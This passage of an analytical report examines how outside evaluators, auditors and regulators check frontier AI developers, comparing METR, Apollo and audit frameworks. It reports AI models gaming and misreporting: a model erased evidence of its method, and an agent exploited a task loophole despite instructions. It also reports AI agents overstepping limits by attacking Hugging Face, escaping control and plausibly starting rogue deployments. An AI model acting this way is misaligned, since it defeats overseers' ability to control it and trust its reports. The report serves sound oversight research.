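Longpre wants a standard form with the details a company needs to reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. A shared system would pass the report to everyone who can help fix the flaw. For example, if one jailbreak works on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all four companies would receive the report, as would firms that build products on those models. He also wants a legal "safe harbour" to protect people from being sued for investigating flaws responsibly. Companies would still have to sort good reports from bad ones. Requesting evidence on the form would help, since the Medicare inbox suggests how easily an important message can sit among hoaxes.

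### Privacy and trade secrets

People who discuss their health or marriage with a chatbot may not want a company to store the conversation, let alone have staff read it. Stored records can also leak or end up in a lawsuit. The GPT-4o update makes this objection harder to answer, because the conversations in which flattery could do the most harm are often the ones people most want to keep private.

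How much monitoring intrudes on users' privacy depends on what the developer is trying to learn. To estimate how often a model fails, the developer can read a small random sample of conversations with the names removed and then delete it. To find an attacker who spreads requests over ten accounts, it has to keep records for a while and link them to particular people. It would be hard to justify keeping such records for every purpose just because detecting some attacks requires them.

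Customer-controlled storage is a reasonable compromise for a bank with its own security staff. It helps much less for someone using a chatbot at home, who has no security team to receive a warning. For home users, automated checks with a short retention period and a strict rule about when an employee may open a conversation would protect privacy better than unlimited storage, though some misuse would go undetected.

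Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to delay an incident report. The affected party needs to know when the event happened, which of its systems a model reached, what the model did there and whether the weakness remains. A developer can share all of this without revealing the model's weights or training methods. Full transcripts are more sensitive, partly because they can expose the victim. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for that reason, but it promised to publish one with light redactions and was discussing an independent review in which METR would see them all.

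Sometimes the affected party wants secrecy as well. A Services Australia official planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. Publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers, so a developer has good reason to wait before telling the public, but this doesn't justify being slow to tell the affected party.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI promises an initial notice of these "as soon as possible". Outsiders have most reason to want a deadline for these cases. OpenAI may have reason to be careful about what it admits, because an Australian government taskforce is considering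 whether the Medicare breach was a crime.

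## Deciding which assessments outsiders must run

OpenAI held the records that could explain the attack on Hugging Face, but it also had the most to lose from an unfavorable explanation. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), reports from OpenAI and outside researchers showed that the attack was much larger and more severe than first reported, and that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control on other occasions.

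A developer doesn't need outside help with every assessment, and outside evaluators don't have enough staff to join them all. Four questions help to decide when an outsider is necessary:

1. Does the assessment need facts from several developers?
2. Does it need secret or legally protected information that the developer may not see?
3. Does the developer gain from one answer?
4. Must others rely on the result without seeing the evidence?

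If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, an outside body has to run the assessment, because the developer can't complete it, however honest and skilled its staff are. If only the third or fourth answer is yes, the developer can do the work, but an outsider should check it. If all four answers are no, the developer can work alone.

Adding up companies' separate reports can overstate the number of attackers, because the same person may use more than one service. Suppose one company finds 400 attackers on its service and another finds 300. If 120 people are on both lists, the companies have found 580 attackers, but adding their reports together gives 700. Neither company can find the overlap without the other's customer records, which privacy law and commercial caution usually stop them from sharing.

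The answer to the second question depends on whose secrets the test requires. If it requires a police file on a terrorist group, that is a reason for an outside body to run it. A model's weights are the developer's own secret, so a test that needs them is one the company has reason to run itself, while letting a few outsiders in to check it.

The answer to the third question is nearly always yes before a release, because a model that stays below a threshold needs fewer safeguards. But developers can also gain from alarming results. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings about a model's abilities help companies by making their technology look powerful. An outside checker therefore can't assume the true figure is always worse than the published one.

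The fourth question is about trust. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of that evidence, but without METR they would have had to trust Anthropic's.

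The possible harm from a wrong answer should decide how much checking is worth paying for, but none of the four questions covers it. A company that claims its model writes the best poetry gains from the claim, and customers can't see all its evidence, but the claim doesn't need an outside audit because little harm would result if it were false.

### Public bodies or private firms

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, ask whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves or leave it to private auditors. They compare nine existing auditing regimes, nearly all in the United States. In aviation, public bodies help to write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

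Stein and colleagues draw a three-step method from these cases. The first step is to judge how critical an audit is, which depends on the possible harm to other people, the uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could build them. The need for many audits is a reason to use private firms, because a public body can't easily expand to do them all. The third is to choose an auditor whose independence and resources fit the results of the first two steps.

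For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks.

The four questions and the method of Stein and colleagues both take account of sensitive information. The first step of the method also weighs the severity of the harm, which the four questions leave out. But Stein and colleagues mostly consider audits of one company at a time, so their method is less useful for assessments that need facts from several companies. It makes sense to use the four questions first, to find out whether an outsider is necessary, and then the method to choose one.

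Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry but do not measure how well the audits work. The aviation regime has had serious failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work. Putting a public body in charge helps little if it hands the critical judgements back to the manufacturer.

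### Applying the four questions

| Assessment | Who should run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults early in development | Developer alone | It gains from the truth, and nobody outside relies on the result |
| Ability of its own model | Developer with outside checking | It knows the model best, but gains from a score below the threshold |
| Strength of safeguards | Developer with outside checking | It can see every safeguard, but the public has to rely on its report |
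| Trials of uplift with people | Developer with outside checking | It can supply a version that doesn't refuse, but its choice of comparison group could favour it |
| How much AI speeds up its own research | Developer with outside checking | The evidence is inside the company, which may want to look fast or safe |
| Investigation of an incident | Developer with outside checking | It has the records, but gains from a mild finding |
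| Comparison with rivals' closed models | Outside body only | It needs rivals' models with safeguards off, including unreleased ones |
| Attackers' intent and numbers | Outside body only | It needs police and intelligence files, and records from several services |
| Interaction between firms' agents | Outside body only | It needs several companies' agents and their customers' settings |
| Effects on society | Outside body only | It needs use of every company's models and protected data on work, health and education |
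| Total risk across firms | Outside body only | It needs facts from every developer and from government |

The first row applies only until the developer's staff start using the model for real work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. A fault during such work could harm people outside the company, as the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal showed, so outsiders have a reason to check the tests.

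Whether outsiders must run an assessment can depend on its scope. A developer can test a rival's open-weight model itself, and an outsider can check the comparison. METR has evaluated released models from DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement, and public institutes make similar comparisons. A developer can also investigate an incident that involves only its own agents, but if another company's agents took part, the developer would lack that company's records.

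Even when only an outside body can run an assessment, a developer has to supply its part of the data, and it can run small trials of its own. For example, it could have its shopping agent bargain with a rival's public one. The developer would learn something about those two agents, but nothing about the private instructions that thousands of businesses have given theirs.

Effects on society are even harder to see from inside one company. A developer may notice that more students are asking for complete essays, but it can't tell whether those students can still write essays without help. A school authority could test them and compare their results with those of students who use another company's model or none.

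### METR's report on four companies

METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed several companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR studied what the models could do, whether they pursued the goals their developers intended, and how well the companies monitored them.

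METR mainly asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

METR was less worried that such a deployment would last. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's view that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected both to become easier for agents in the following months unless companies improved their alignment, security and monitoring.

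The report includes cases that an outsider would have struggled to find through a public interface. OpenAI told one internal model to use particular software for a task. The model ignored the instruction and added code that erased evidence of how it had reached its answer. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its task even though a programmer had told it not to cheat.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months after the report came out, and OpenAI was slow to notice. This is consistent with METR's conclusion, which was about a company that was actively investigating, because OpenAI wasn't. But it shows how much the reassuring half of the conclusion depended on a company knowing it had something to look for.

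METR called the exercise a pilot assessment, and it had clear limits. The agents it studied were at least a month old when METR published the results. It covered four American companies, so its findings did not cover xAI or any Chinese developer. It also addressed only one threat model and did not assess misuse by criminals.

METR found that agents at several companies could plausibly go rogue, but it did not combine the companies' risks to estimate the chance that this happens at one or more of them in a given year. That estimate would require knowing how often agents try, how often monitoring stops them, and whether the same weakness affects every company.

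METR's second exercise, from August to October 2026, led to the November report on the pace of research, which covered only Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the main result, that scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of a general ability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

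OpenAI published its own study the same month. According to Mother Jones, the company found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, and it released richer data than METR had been able to. AI may have sped up Anthropic's work more than OpenAI's, or METR's study of Anthropic and OpenAI's study of itself may have measured different things. The two studies can't show which is true, but an outsider could find out by using the same method at both companies.

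### What regular audits would add

Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants outside auditors to examine whole companies regularly. Under the plan Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would get secure access to non-public information.

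The argument for auditing a whole company is that an audit of one part can be accurate about that part and misleading about the rest. An auditor might find that a company's main chatbot is well protected but miss an internal tool with much wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Or it might guard its public service carefully but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had praised.

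Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, each of which relies less on the company's word. The costs are their own loose estimates, and the dates assumed early investment:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can detect | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangers and gaps in one system | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Careless practice and favourable selection of results, in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
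| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff about how they really make decisions, and confirm that the model it examined is the one the company has released. The audit's conclusions would expire when the company changed something important. This would help with a problem in METR's findings, which described agents from several months earlier.

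Audits would help most with the assessments that a developer runs with outside checking. They would help less with those that only an outside body can run, because each audit covers one company. An auditor with several clients could notice that they all share a weakness, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit. But nobody would be responsible for estimating how that weakness affects the world as a whole.

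The plan also leaves out structural risks, such as a gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, or a society that copes badly with power cuts because so much of its economy depends on AI. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose auditing for these risks, but did not design their framework to cover them. They compared their four categories of risk with 300 recent entries in an incident database, and found that the categories covered every incident involving advanced general-purpose AI and significant harm. This is weak evidence that the omitted risks are small, because an incident database records events, and a slow loss of skills may never produce one.

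### What the rules require

The main rules say much more about what a developer must report than about who must check it:

| Rule | From when | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | AI Act duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Companies that sign bring in independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any |
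| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No independent verification in the version of January 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 2026 | Companies agree to have an external auditor; voluntary |

The EU Code goes furthest of the first three. A company that signs it must have qualified outsiders evaluate its most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

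Kwon and Casper found that the Code lets companies set their own level of acceptable risk and decide when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. The Code requires detailed assessments of a model's abilities only when a company releases the model to others. A general policy document is enough for models used only inside the company.

The California and New York laws rely mainly on reports from the companies. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both laws also require summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper found that regulators receive these summaries without the test data behind them, and that neither law sets up a way to verify them independently. A regulator might therefore learn that a company considers its internal agents safe but be unable to check.

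Two other California bills concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Such rules could improve checks on individual companies, but neither bill, as introduced, gave anyone the job of assessing several companies together.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. A company could break its promise without legal penalty. The accord's rules each apply within a single company, so an auditor would examine only that company.

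None of the four rules in the table requires anyone to compare rivals' closed models with their safeguards off, test several companies' agents together, or estimate total risk across firms. The police and intelligence services already study attackers, but these rules don't require them to turn what they know into an estimate that developers could use. A state receives the developer's report of an incident, but no outsider has to investigate it. OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack, but another company could keep outsiders out.

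### Who answers for total risk?

Of these gaps, the lack of an owner for total risk matters most. Suppose each of five companies accepts a 1% yearly chance that its models cause a catastrophe, and the risks are independent:

> Chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If society were willing to accept a total risk of 1% from five companies, each would have to stay at about 0.2%. A sixth company would lower the limit for the other five. But no authority has set a total to divide among them.

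*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why the gap persists. Preparing for failures that affect everyone benefits everyone a little, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity, so each company does better if the others do the preparing. The harm may also spread through cloud providers, power companies and public agencies, none of which has authority over the rest.

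Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha describes experiments based on climate policy, in which players could avoid a disaster if they contributed enough money between them. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A public estimate of total risk might help companies agree on limits, though a very wide estimate could leave them about as uncertain as those players.

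Mengesha proposes a public register of emergency plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for each one. They could lose a bond for not acting as promised. The register would show where plans clash or where nobody has a plan, but not how likely each scenario is.

A body assessing total risk would need to collect each company's records of misuse and incidents in confidence, remove double counting, and combine the results with police and intelligence estimates. It would also need to add the risk from open-weight models, which have no single operator to report on them. It should publish the total as a dated range. Stein and colleagues note that public bodies can have the security clearances and legal mandates for such work, so a government institute seems a better choice than a private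 auditor. Several governments would have to share their results because the developers are in different countries.

The body would also need legal power to demand information. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can't find out on their own which internal systems a company has, so they may not know what to ask for. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which companies to approach.

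### The case against outside assessment

Outsiders usually know less about a model than the people who built it. They may use a poor scaffold and underestimate the model's ability, and they have few experts. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. Based on staffing in other industries, Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, with up to a dozen people collecting evidence on a single threat. They call this a rough first estimate.

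Giving outsiders access creates risks. If an outsider leaked a model's weights, the leak could do more harm than the fault they were looking for, and an auditor with several clients might carry one company's methods to another. Secure rooms and small teams reduce these risks but slow the work.

Level 2 audits of five companies might cost around $5 million, which is small compared with the damage that OpenAI defines as severe harm. The expense would be much harder on a new company with one model, which is a reason to match the level of audit to the risk.

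Outsiders also face political pressure. A government could press its own institute to pass a favored domestic company or fail a foreign rival. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution so much power over AI. But private bodies have interests too. Leicht objects that some funders support both evaluation groups and the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. He also warns that if companies release models despite worrying results, people will get used to ignoring such results.

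These objections justify letting the developer test its own model while outsiders check the work. This arrangement uses the developer's greater skill, exposes its secrets to fewer people, and lets the outsider concentrate on a sample. The objections don't justify returning estimates of total risk or of how many attackers there are to developers, who lack the facts to make them.

Suppose a developer reports 200 test results, of which ten are wrong in its favour. An outsider repeats 40 of them, chosen at random. The first wrong result has a 160 in 200 chance of being outside the sample, the next has 159 in 199, and so on for all ten:

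> Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (160/200 × 159/199 × … × 151/191) ≈ 90%

An outsider who repeats a random fifth of the developer's tests will probably discover that something is wrong if several results are misreported. If only one is, the chance of finding it is 20%, and that result could be the one that kept the model below a threshold. The outsider should therefore repeat every test that decided the rating and sample the rest at random. The outsider should also ask which tests the developer considered but did not run, because a sample of the reported results cannot include them.

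## Judging an outside assessment

An outside evaluator can report honestly on everything it saw and still give a false impression, if the developer decided what it would see. Before relying on the findings, a reader should check the terms of the assessment:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question? | The evaluator, after looking for the largest risks | The developer |
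| Which models and records were open? | A dated list, including what the evaluator asked for and did not get | "Deep access", with no details |
| How much time, and how many people? | Enough to repeat tests and follow up surprises | A few days |
| Who paid? | Someone with no stake in the result | The developer, with more work to offer |
| Who could redact? | The developer, for narrow reasons fixed beforehand | The developer, for reasons it need not give |
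| Does the report disclose redactions? | Yes, and the evaluator may dispute them | Readers cannot tell whether anything is missing |
| Could the result change a decision? | The board receives it before deciding | It arrives after the release |

The choice of question matters because a report can be accurate about everything it covers and still miss the worst fault. Suppose a company has ten monitoring systems and knows that one is weak. An evaluator with time for only four has a 40% chance of examining the weak one if it picks at random, and no chance if the company picks four good ones.

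A reader judging an outside assessment should ask how much of the evidence a person read, as well as how many people worked on it and for how long. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

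When companies can redact assessments secretly, readers have less reason to trust even the reports that nobody redacted. Suppose 30 of every 100 assessments find a serious fault, and companies remove it from the public version in half of those cases without saying so. The public then sees 85 reports that show no serious fault, but in 15 of those cases (about 18%) the assessment found one. If evaluators can mark what the company removed, readers know which reports to doubt.

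### Why tests of the finished model come too late

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons why they are not enough:

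- Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before the public gets access. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor.
- The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider who has only the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, so Apollo Research wants outsiders to be able to study a model's inner workings.

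Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo also describes earlier practice a little too broadly. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other subjects. But those tests don't answer Apollo's second point, because someone who receives an early checkpoint still can't see how the company monitors it.

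Outsiders also need to test after release. UK AISI suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best during training or deployment, after significant changes such as a new tool, and when outside research lets users draw out new abilities. Most of these occasions come after release.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

By mid-September the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

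1. **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them an amount that depends on their findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** They bring different expertise and may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
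4. **Protection from retaliation.** This includes lawsuits, and it requires funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get what senior employees doing similar work get, including private conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The letter does not bar the developer from paying the evaluator. A fixed fee would satisfy the first condition, but an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be gentle. The exception for intellectual property could also cause trouble. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, explains that the information a company considers most valuable may be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

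### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, each with one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of their access. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

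The two researchers had much deeper access than an ordinary pre-release test allows, but the exercise was small. They had at most 32 working days between them.

METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards. The assessment seems to have changed what the company did. But METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes, so anyone who relies on the system today has to take OpenAI's word for them. The findings also describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise.

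Publication was the weakest part of the assessment. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The summary shows that the monitoring had gaps, but it may leave out the most serious ones. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

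### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates models, and Goodfire develops ways to analyse their inner workings.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
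| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting planned; terms less specific than Apollo's |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Public reporting planned; terms less specific than Apollo's |
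| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. If they work every weekday, together they will have about 520 working days, 16 times as many as the summer pilot had. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they can query intermediate checkpoints and examine training results alongside the available reasoning and the rewards the model received. This should help them find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its developers.

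Apollo seems to have chosen its own questions. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists the four claims Apollo will examine and was published on 1 October, six weeks before OpenAI announced the agreement. But the agreement limits the work to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

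In Apollo's account, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information before publication, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

Apollo's use of conversations with staff is more restricted. It can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and no record proves it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

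METR can set its own priorities within the training run and choose its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

It is hard to call Goodfire's role an independent assessment. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers debug training, so if it later judged the resulting model, it would partly be judging its own work. thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

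It is less clear whether any of these assessments could change a decision. OpenAI says they complement its safety cases, the structured arguments it wants before continuing a frontier training run, so a bad finding could in principle affect a run. But OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 the day after it announced the agreements, and it could release another model in the four months before Apollo finishes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on development decisions.

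### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics soon complained that the November agreements offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR report on WXPR, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

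Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem to an outsider may not want the company to know, so this rule could deter the people with the most to tell.

Mother Jones objects that the company has the final say over too much of what outsiders can examine for the investigation to be independent. The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, which is that its parent company is suing OpenAI. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's earlier commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the voluntary White House Accord and did not mention that commitment.

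OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. It says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about the promise. An OpenAI employee studying the same questions could read internal messages and talk to colleagues without being limited to a list. But the agreements can produce good evidence on narrower questions. For example, Apollo does not need access to Slack to test whether a checkpoint tries to undermine its monitors, though it might need that access to learn that staff had already seen a checkpoint do this.

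### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

METR doesn't get access to customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (how Anthropic builds them), though Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review when the question justifies it. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

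These terms come much closer to an employee's access than OpenAI's do, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve it |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can dispute redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. METR and SecureBio are both outside evaluators of Anthropic, but readers would learn less from a favourable report by SecureBio than from one by METR, because Anthropic could have refused to let SecureBio publish an unfavourable one.

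Even under METR's terms, readers may not see the evidence. Its November report had redactions, although readers at least knew that evidence was missing.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on private donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AISI. This makes it easier for METR to publish bad news about a developer, but how much work it can do depends on what its donors give.

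Anthropic chose a different arrangement for its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

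Accenture therefore seems to fail the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, which excludes evaluators with other significant business with the developer. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's own requirement, as Clubic describes it, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. The practical case for using such a firm is that a large consultancy can supply many more people than a small nonprofit, and someone has to pay them. But a damaging report could lose Accenture its other business with Anthropic as well as its evaluation fee, so readers should give more weight to its criticisms of Anthropic than to its praise.

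Critics of private auditors compare these conflicts to those in accountancy, and some think only government regulation would solve them. Anthropic prefers to compare outside assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. One obvious difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike banks, choose who examines them.

### Secrets on both sides

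Developers fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because the few groups able to do this work tend to serve several companies. METR, for example, has had people inside both OpenAI and Anthropic this year. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, partly because of this fear. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

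Evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that a developer could use to train its model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy". Some solutions are technical, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how evaluators could study a model's inner workings remotely without exposing the developer's data.

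Other precautions are organisational. The METR team at Anthropic works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Apollo Research suggests that an evaluator could study sensitive material and report only a conclusion. Both arrangements protect secrets, but readers who see only a conclusion have to trust the evaluator, and a closed team can't easily compare one company with another.

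### What embedding cannot reveal

With better terms, an embedded evaluator could see more of one company, but not more of its rivals or of what people do with AI elsewhere. An evaluator with full access to OpenAI could find out whether the company's monitors work, but not whether criminals switch to an open-weight model once they are blocked.

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter accept that embedding can't meet every need. They also want companies to publish more and give independent researchers broader access. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments cannot replace a company's own safety work.

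Putting the same evaluator in several companies would widen the view. Apollo Research argues that an outside group can build up expertise in detecting deceptive models and spread the cost over many developers, but only if such assessments become normal practice. The evaluator would also have more chances to catch a rare fault. Suppose a dangerous behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 runs at each of four companies, and the evaluator examines 5,000 runs at each:

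> Chance of seeing it at one company = 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%
>
> Chance of seeing it at one or more of the four = 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If an outside evaluator finds a fault in one company's model and can't tell other companies, only that company knows to look for it. Contracts could set out in advance what an evaluator may pass on, such as the type of fault, how often it occurred and how to test for it. Other companies could use this information without learning anything about the first company's architecture or training methods.

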